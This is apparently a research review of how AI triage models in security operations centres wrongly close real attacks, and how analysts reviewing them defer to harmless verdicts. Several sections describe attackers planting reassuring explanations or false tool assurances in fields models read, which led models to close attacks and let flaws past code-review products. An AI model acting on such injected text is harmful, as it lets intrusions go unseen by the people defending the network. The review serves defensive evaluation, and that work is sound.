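A stricter rule for closing doesn't help if the model is confidently wrong about an attack. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, found that this can happen with unfamiliar attacks. They trained detectors to judge requests to websites, leaving out one family of attacks at a time. One family was path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file path to reach files the website should keep private.

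When ModernBERT, a small language model, had trained on the other attack families but not on path traversal, it estimated less than a 5% chance of an attack for 37% to 60% of the path traversal attacks, depending on the training run. At that estimate, closing the alert would have a higher expected reward than escalating it under Canale's reward, even with the fivefold penalty. When training included path traversal, ModernBERT escalated nearly all of the same requests.

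Two commercial "decision models", Jev and Clef, which answer a question with a probability and no written reasoning, did much better without training on the task. They escalated at least 97.6% of every attack family, at thresholds that let them escalate about 5% of legitimate requests. But the attacks are public, so Jev and Clef may have seen them in training. In a separate test on recent attacks, Jev also escalated 37% of requests in which the researchers had replaced the attack with harmless values, so it was reacting partly to the form of the request.

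The requests were not alerts, and the models couldn't investigate them. Still, both studies suggest that developers should test a triage model on kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, because results on familiar attacks can look much better.

### A fixed policy on what the model may close

Canale's remedy is to limit the model's authority with fixed rules. Alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, as do rare and severe warnings. The model judges the rest and can close an alert only with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

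Across three simulations, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy guaranteed that 102 of these would reach analysts. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdicts, and all of them reached analysts too. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. This was mainly because a single attack tends to produce several alerts, rather than because the model recognised the attacks. The detection software in this version also raises alerts about people and machines connected to a suspicious one, which gives the model more chances to get one right but makes more work for analysts.

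The sample is also small. A system that loses 10% of such attacks would have about a 7% chance of losing none in 25. Gemini 4 lost four attacks in three new simulations that Canale generated after settling the design. Two of the four were of types that Canale hadn't used to tune the detection rules.

The policy gives less protection when a model's stated confidence is uninformative. When Qwen3-4B, trained with one supervised pass, replaced Gemini, it lost 15 of the 25 attacks. It always reported 90% confidence, so the confidence rule never stopped it from closing an alert. After two passes it lost none, although it still reported 90% every time.

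All these figures depend on one person's idea of what attacks and innocent activity look like, because Canale wrote both the simulator and the detection rules. Canale had also proposed the design that the study tests. The trained models learned from the same simulator that was used to test them. The two-day simulations had about 49 attacks a day at a company of 200 people, far more than a real SOC would see, and every log the design needs was available.

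The detection software found the planted intruders only once when run on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory with a limit of 100 false alarms a day. A model reviewing its alerts would have had almost no true ones to judge. The simulation is therefore evidence that a change, such as removing identity context, makes a model miss more attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how many attacks a working SOC would miss.

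### Earlier verdicts and assurances from tools

Researchers could test whether a model defers to an earlier verdict by showing it the same alert with and without a colleague's note saying the alert is harmless. No published triage experiment appears to have done this. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite a test in which a single added opinion changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions, but those decisions weren't about SOC alerts.

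Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, ran a similar experiment on code review. They gave eight models 435 pieces of code with a known flaw and 435 corrected versions. When the instructions added that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE", Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 12 percentage points lower than with neutral instructions. Qwen3 Coder's was 18 points lower, while GPT-5.2's was essentially unchanged. A milder note, that the code had passed its security checks, lowered Claude's rate by about 2 points and Qwen's by about 5.

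Across the study's tests, models that flagged less of the flawed code also flagged less of the corrected code, by almost the same amount. The notes therefore changed the models' thresholds for flagging code, not their ability to tell good code from bad. A person who trusted the earlier analysis might reasonably flag less code too, and the models were given no sign that the researchers had attached the same note to all the code. But the flaws were visible in the code, and the models missed some that they had found without the note.

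In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested claims that a model could check. They gave models notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis tool and concerned specific safeguards, such as a test that a value is within its allowed range. They falsely described missing safeguards as present in some notes and present safeguards as missing in others. They compared both kinds with true notes about the same operations, in 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations.

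False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing safeguard and found it. Models also disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. This may be because finding a safeguard settles the question, while confirming that there is none requires reading everything. An analyst has the same difficulty when someone says that antivirus software has dealt with a threat, as Hospital C's supplier did in the attack on Ireland's health service.

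Telling the models to be sceptical didn't work reliably. The most successful instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, improved accuracy by 18 points at first but failed when the researchers tried it on new code. Checking each note separately and then showing the model which ones had turned out false worked better. It raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

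### Reassuring descriptions and the fear of false alarms

Canale's study tested the effect of reassuring text on triage. When fields that an attacker can write to contained plausible explanations, Gemini 4 closed 17% and Flash-Lite 56% of the targeted attacks that they had otherwise left open. Bare instructions to the model caused only one extra closure, by Flash-Lite. The study didn't test honest but mistaken explanations from colleagues, which a SOC probably encounters far more often.

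*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test on code that varied only the description. Six models judged 247 files with a known flaw and 250 corrected files. In the most reassuring version, the instructions stated that the code didn't contain that type of flaw.

| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral | Flawed files flagged, reassuring | Corrected files flagged, neutral | Corrected files flagged, reassuring |
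|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 4% | 97% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 96% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 88% | 71% |

The models had high detection rates under neutral instructions mostly because they flagged nearly everything. Some warnings about corrected files were justified, because the files contained other flaws. Even so, the reassuring description mainly made the models less likely to raise a warning. Opus 4.5 was the least affected, and its drop in detection wasn't statistically significant. Alexopoulos and colleagues also showed that misleading descriptions could get known flaws past two working code-review products, and that removing the descriptions restored detection.

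Instructions can have a similar effect even when they don't describe the code. In one test, Shahriar and colleagues told models that correctly identifying safe code keeps work moving and avoids delays from false alarms. The models' detection rate was on average 25 percentage points lower than with neutral instructions. This is the closest experimental parallel to a SOC that praises fast closure, although the models received only a sentence and no reward. When the researchers instead warned that a missed flaw could lead to a serious breach, detection hardly changed. In some categories the models were already finding about 90% of the flaws, which left little room for improvement.

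The wording of Canale's own instructions may therefore have mattered. Canale told every model that legitimate activity which looks suspicious is common, and gave examples such as nightly backups and travel. That is true of most SOCs, but in the main test more than half of the alerts came from attacks. Canale didn't test the models without this statement, so its effect on the number of lost attacks is unknown.

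### Rarity

People find fewer targets when targets are rare, but nobody appears to have tested this in language models by running the same triage task with different shares of true alerts. In most studies, attacks make up a far larger share of cases than they would in a SOC. For example, *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) tests models on sorting suspicious programs, half of which are malware. *TRIAGE-CPG* notes that detection rates don't depend on this share, but that assumes the model would give the same verdicts if malware were rare.

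*HIDBench* covers several sets of computer records in which attacks make up very different shares of the activity. Models did well on one set even though attacks were rare in it, because the attacker's behaviour stood out. But the sets also differ in noise and types of attack, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, varied only the rarity of failures. Three small models repeatedly used a software tool that failed at rates from one in five to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest at one failure in 20, averaging 28 words, and settled at 17 to 19 words at the lowest rates. The experiment measured the length of explanations and the models' stated confidence, not whether they noticed the failures, so it provides little evidence about missed attacks.

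The rarity of attacks can affect a model only through its training or its input. If each alert starts a fresh session, the model has no information that the previous thousand were harmless unless its training or instructions suggest it. A controlled test would therefore have to vary the share of attacks in the training data, in the instructions' description of the queue, or in the earlier alerts still in the model's context.

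### Position in a long queue

SOCs can save money by putting many alerts through one session or prompt. No published triage experiment appears to have measured whether this changes the verdicts, but two studies of other kinds of judgement suggest it could.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about program code, online comments and meals. Each test question came either in a fresh session or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, 90% of which had received the same answer. The earlier answers shifted the models' next answer towards the majority answer by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model was initially uncertain, and code review was the most affected subject.

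Earlier answers influenced the model no more after 50 questions than after 5, whereas Sawyer and colleagues found a decline in people towards the end of a watch. A model seems to pick up the pattern of recent answers almost at once. The effect may depend on the wording of the question, because a run of "no" answers had more influence than a run of "yes" answers. In a queue of harmless alerts, "Is this malicious?" produces a run of "no", while "Is this safe to close?" produces a run of "yes".

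In Xie and Alanwar's *Judged in Company* (2026), small models judged items in batches of 25. Shuffling the same 2,000 items into different batches changed 11% to 22% of their decisions on whether comments were harmful and whether students' answers were correct. Slightly larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Overall agreement with human judges barely changed, because some items became more likely to pass and others less likely.

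If alerts behave the same way, a SOC could test its model twice and get the same false-closure rate even though the model closed different attacks each time. Taking a majority vote over nine orders helps only partly, since more than half of the changes between batches remained. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving the model one ambiguous item at a time. Reusing the stored instructions shared by every item would recover most of the savings from batching.

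## Models in working SOCs and the people who review them

A triage model in a working SOC often depends on analysts' earlier decisions. Their past closures may supply its training examples, the old cases it compares new alerts with, its written instructions, and the exclusions that stop some alerts from appearing. If one of those closures was wrong, the model can repeat the mistake. Analysts who review its work may not notice, either because they never see the alerts it closes or because they tend to agree with it.

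### How past closures reach a model

Microsoft Defender Experts is a service in which Microsoft's analysts investigate incidents for customers. According to *How Microsoft Defender Experts uses AI to cut through the noise* (ShailyGoel, 2025), the service's classification system draws on hundreds of thousands of past investigations by these analysts. It uses the evidence, customer details and threat information to score how similar each new incident is to those cases. If the incident is similar enough to past false positives, the system grades it as noise. ShailyGoel, who works at Microsoft, doesn't say whether a language model does any of this.

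Other companies use past decisions as training data. CrowdStrike trained its triage product, Charlotte AI, on millions of decisions by analysts at Falcon Complete, its monitoring service. CrowdStrike calls these decisions "curated", so someone presumably selected or corrected them, but the company doesn't explain how. One wrong label among millions should make little difference to a trained model, but the model could learn a mistake that many analysts make habitually. In a system that looks up similar cases, a single wrong closure could decide the verdict if it is the closest match.

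A language model could also look up and read past cases before judging an alert. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Many of them considered this kind of triage feasible and useful, but none were using it.

Analysts' conclusions can also reach a model as written guidance. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. The obvious remedy is to tell the model about the backups. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourteen-month study of a university SOC where analysts could write standing instructions for an AI assistant, including when to abandon a line of inquiry. During one investigation, an analyst told the assistant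 that nothing ending in the university's domain name was malicious. If that were a standing instruction, the assistant would also clear a university machine that an intruder had taken over.

Microsoft Sentinel lets engineers exclude activity from a detection query. A triage model that starts work when an alert arrives never receives the excluded activity, so replacing the model with a better one wouldn't help. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with too many alerts, and warns that sophisticated attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

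### How one mistake could spread

Suppose an intruder copies files out of a network at night, and an analyst mistakes the copying for a backup and closes the alert. The SOC's triage system stores the case. The next night's alert closely resembles it, so the system closes that one too and stores its own verdict. After a month there are 30 matching closures, all of which depend on one analyst's judgement. To someone checking the alert's history, they would look like strong evidence that the activity is harmless.

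Automated triage can repeat a judgement very quickly. Rapid7 (2025), a security company, describes a customer whose systems raised over 8,000 alerts in a short time. Rapid7's AI identified all of them as benign without human help, and Rapid7 considers those verdicts correct. But the alerts probably had only one or a few causes, so if the AI had misjudged a cause, it could have repeated the mistake thousands of times.

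Nobody appears to have measured how much a false closure affects later verdicts in a real system. A researcher could add one to a copy of a SOC's case history, run later alerts through the triage system with and without it, and count the verdicts that change.

Microsoft has a safeguard against this kind of repetition. ShailyGoel writes that analysts validate everything the Defender Experts system classifies as noise, and that their feedback improves the system. Their review would catch a repeated mistake if they investigated each incident afresh, but their feedback would reinforce it if they mostly accepted the system's grade.

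### What analysts asked GPT-4

Analysts don't necessarily want a verdict from a model. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the monitoring company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries were about computer commands, usually what a command did, and 22% were requests for help with writing. Only about 4% asked whether something was malicious or a threat.

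Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts kept the decision for themselves, but an explanation can still influence whether they close an alert. GPT-4's answers about commands often included an inference about what someone was trying to do and a warning about suspicious behaviour, so an analyst might take an answer with no such warning as reassurance.

GPT-4 also had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It therefore lacked information it needed to judge most alerts, which may be why so few people asked it to. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether its answers were right or whether they changed anyone's verdict. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes a planned follow-up that will use two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' accounts of their experience.

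### An AI companion in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues built an assistant, the "Companion", that did much more of the work. Two doctoral students joined a large university's SOC as tier-1 analysts and developed the Companion while handling alerts. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small language model. Given a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert), it searched logs, looked up addresses in threat databases, identified the device and its owner, and drafted a closing report with a verdict and a recommendation. It couldn't close tickets or change anything in the SOC's systems.

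For the last four months, experienced analysts could use the Companion on any ticket they chose. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of the tickets. Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 tickets, but kept its verdict on only 72. The table, partly calculated from the published counts, shows how the verdicts changed.

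| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them towards harmless. They overruled none of the Companion's 38 benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been correct, or the analysts may have accepted them too readily.

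Of the 26 alerts that analysts changed from uncertain to benign, 15 came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. Attackers use them to control machines they have broken into, but students also set them up for ordinary reasons. The analysts knew this, but the Companion lacked that information. Banstola and colleagues describe its uncertainty as "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure". The analysts were probably right about most of these tickets. But knowing that most tunnels are harmless doesn't show which ones are malicious, so the changes could reflect either sound local knowledge or a learned habit of dismissing these alerts.

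The seven outright disagreements included one clear mistake by the Companion, which reported malware on a machine because the alert's background notes mentioned malware. In four others, the firewall had blocked incoming traffic that matched the signature of an attacker's control server. The analysts closed these alerts as benign because the traffic hadn't got through, although it was an attempted attack if the signature was right.

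On all 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, the analyst also deleted the Companion's statement of doubt from the report. Anyone who later used these reports to train a model, or to look up similar cases, would find a confident closure and no sign that the evidence had been unclear.

### Screenshots and trust

Analysts initially didn't trust the Companion's text, even when it was accurate, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts used it on 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks of the deployment and on 48% in the last four. Other changes and the analysts' shifts also affected usage, but the researchers saw attitudes change noticeably once the Companion included screenshots.

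The screenshots made checking easier because the language model couldn't invent them. They show that a lookup happened and what it returned, but not that it was the right lookup. An analyst who reads only the attached pages could still fail to notice that the Companion skipped a search it should have made. Omissions of this sort led GPT-4.1 to close many attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH.

On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent the Companion nothing after their opening request. Some did check carefully. On 12 tickets they filled in details its searches had missed, and one analyst caught an invented web address by asking where it came from. Another said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The three main users estimated that it saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, and one said this left more time for in-depth analysis.

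Analysts kept the most draft text when they had written the Companion's instructions themselves, with a median overlap of 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign of growing trust. But an assistant that follows an analyst's own routine will also tend to share the analyst's blind spots, so the analyst will find less to correct.

The researchers didn't measure whether the closures were correct. They acknowledge that analysts who had read the Companion's reasoning couldn't judge it independently, and suggest having other analysts redo some of the tickets. There was also no control group, and analysts may have chosen tickets they expected the Companion to handle well, so the study can't show whether the Companion made false closures more or less common.

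Banstola and colleagues say their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. That conclusion is reasonable for the AI's alarms and expressions of doubt, which analysts often overruled. But the study has no example of an analyst disagreeing with a benign verdict, and those are the verdicts that matter for false closures.

### A trial with planted wrong verdicts

Bono (2025) tested this directly in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* by giving analysts some deliberately wrong verdicts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or opening malware.

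In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdict and reasons for each email, and a note that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct. For one malicious email in each person's queue, Bono changed the agent's verdict to harmless and attached a plausible justification taken from a harmless email. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order without knowing about the agent.

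| | Analysts who saw the verdicts | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed malicious emails that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly flagged harmless emails that the agent called harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Missed malicious emails that the agent called malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged harmless emails that the agent called malicious | 54% | 48% |

A wrong "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that analysts missed. This result rests on one email per person, with about 26 misses among 56 people compared with 9 among 52, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no clear difference. As in the university SOC, analysts deferred to the model mainly when its verdict was "harmless".

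The analysts' ability to tell malicious emails from harmless ones hardly changed (by the signal detection method used earlier, d′ was about 1.2 with the agent's harmless verdicts and 1.3 without the agent). But they needed more evidence before calling an email malicious. Some of this shift was sensible given the scoring. The trial awarded four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so, leaving aside the reward for speed, flagging an email earned more points on average if it had more than a 20% chance of being malicious. After a "harmless" verdict that is 95% reliable, that chance is 5%, and an analyst should want evidence nearly five times as likely from a malicious email as from a harmless one before flagging it. The trial therefore shows that deference lets attacks through, but not how much of that deference was automation bias.

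Research outside security gives mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). They had made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, whereas Bono's analysts saw the verdict from the start. Liu and Gao cite research showing that people rely less on an AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation, so a SOC could ask reviewers to record their own verdict first.

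The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. In a SOC, a reviewer can agree with a closure in one click but may have to start an investigation to disagree.

### Who checks what the model closes

Almost all the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed rated over-reliance the highest of the five risks they discussed, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. One SOC manager expected reviews to lapse gradually, because people skip one when the model has been working fine, "and then they skip it again and again".

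Whether anyone reviews a closure depends on the product. *SherAgent* (2026), for example, describes an AI investigator whose results SOC staff spot-check every day.

| System | What happens after a harmless verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender Experts | Analysts validate everything classed as noise | ShailyGoel |
| Microsoft's phishing agent | The product resolves the email and analysts don't review it | Bono |
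| Rapid7's alert triage | The system records its decision and people can intervene | Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) |
| SherAgent | Staff spot-check investigation results daily | *SherAgent* |
| University Companion | An analyst closes every ticket | Banstola and colleagues |

Analysts who see only the alerts a model escalates can complain to its developers about needless escalations, but not about attacks whose alerts it closed. Such complaints will tend to push the model towards closing more alerts, as they do with tier-1 analysts.

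Bono defends the phishing agent's approach by arguing that analysts would usually agree with its harmless verdicts. The trial's figures suggest that a review would catch more errors than this implies. In Microsoft's internal tests, the agent's sensitivity was about 80%, so it would resolve about 20 of every 100 malicious emails as harmless without human review. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had wrongly called harmless, which would be about 11 of those 20.

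If malicious emails were as common as in Microsoft's sample (about 12%), though, analysts would have to read about 740 resolved emails to find those 11, and would wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones. If the agent's verdict were hidden from them, they would catch about 17 malicious emails but wrongly flag about 250 harmless ones. A SOC might reasonably decide that neither kind of review is worthwhile, but it would be accepting missed attacks to save time.

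### What the accuracy figures count

ShailyGoel writes that the Defender Experts system triages half of all noise "with 100% precision", and later that it removed half the noise from the queue "with 100% accuracy". Precision would be the share of incidents graded as noise that really were noise, while accuracy would also cover the incidents the system left for analysts. ShailyGoel doesn't give the number of incidents, the period, or how Microsoft established the right answers.

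The number matters because nearly all alerts are harmless. If one in 1,000 were true, a system that labeled 500 random alerts as noise without reading them would have about a 61% chance of 100% precision. The source of the right answers matters as much. If they came from the analysts who validate the system's decisions, 100% precision means those analysts never disagreed with it, and Bono's trial shows that analysts can agree with a harmless verdict on a malicious email.

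Bono's paper shows that a perfect score can be misleading. The phishing agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails collected for the trial, but only 11 were malicious. An agent that misses one in five malicious emails would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Microsoft measured a sensitivity of about 80% on its large random samples.

Rapid7 advertises a figure of 99.93%, with wording that varies. It is a "benign alert accuracy" and a "benign alert closure rate" on the same page, while in a press release Rapid7 says that its AI "closes benign alerts with 99.93% accuracy". Applied to 10,000 alerts, ten of them true, these phrases could mean quite different things:

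- If the AI closes 99.93% of harmless alerts, it needlessly escalates about seven, and the figure leaves open how many of the ten true alerts it catches.
- If 99.93% of its closures are correct, it wrongly closes about seven of the ten true alerts.

The second reading would make the product very poor at catching attacks, so Rapid7 may well mean the first, which doesn't measure missed attacks. The denominator is unclear too. Rapid7 gives the figure alongside "more than 8 trillion weekly alerts", but 0.07% of 8 trillion is 5.6 billion, far more than any SOC could review. Rapid7 also says that automation saves over 200 analyst hours a week. At four minutes an alert, that is about 3,000 alerts a week, a more plausible number for people to have judged differently.

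CrowdStrike is clearer about what it measures against. Its figure of over 98% for Charlotte AI is the rate of agreement with Falcon Complete's analysts, so a model scores higher if it repeats the analysts' mistakes, as it does on Microsoft's GUIDE dataset. Even if the analysts were always right, 98% agreement would allow 200 disagreements in 10,000 alerts, which could include all ten true alerts. None of the three companies gives a false-closure rate with these figures.

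### How many closures an audit must check

A SOC can't learn much about its own false closures from a small random sample. Suppose one closure in 10,000 is false. If one alert in 1,000 is true, the model is closing about a tenth of the true alerts. The chance that n randomly chosen closures are all correct is 0.9999 to the power n. For a 95% chance of including at least one false closure, that must fall to 5%:

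n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

Checking 30,000 closures at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for one analyst. Checking them at Expel's rate of 20 a day would take more than four years, and the SOC would probably have replaced the model by then.

This assumes the reviewer recognises every false closure. If reviewers missed 46% of them, as Bono's analysts did when they saw the agent's verdict, the sample would need about 55,000 closures. At the 17% miss rate of the analysts who worked without the agent, it would need about 36,000. Finding one error in 30,000 closures would still be consistent with a true rate between about one in a million and one in 5,000.

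A SOC can improve its chances of finding wrongly closed alerts by checking the riskiest closures first, such as those where the model's searches returned nothing. Finding one mistake may also help reviewers find others, because a model that has misread one alert has probably misread similar ones. But a sample chosen this way doesn't give the overall error rate.

Planting attacks takes much less work than searching through thousands of harmless closures for a test case, because every planted attack is a true alert. If the model closes a tenth of true alerts, 29 independent planted attacks give a 95% chance of seeing at least one false closure. If the model closed 10 of 100 planted attacks, the SOC could estimate the model's false-closure rate at between about 5% and 18%.

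Someone has to prepare those attacks, though tools such as SAIBERSOC can assemble them from recorded traffic. Attack traffic fed to the SOC's sensors tests the detection rules and their exclusions as well as the model, while an alert pasted into the model's queue tests only the model. If analysts review closures, the SOC can also test the analysts by not telling them which alerts it planted.

The results apply only to the kinds of attack that the SOC thought to plant. If the planted attacks are noisier than real ones, the measured rate will be too low. Planted attacks also can't reveal a real intruder whose alerts the model has already closed, so a SOC still has reason to re-examine some of its real closures.
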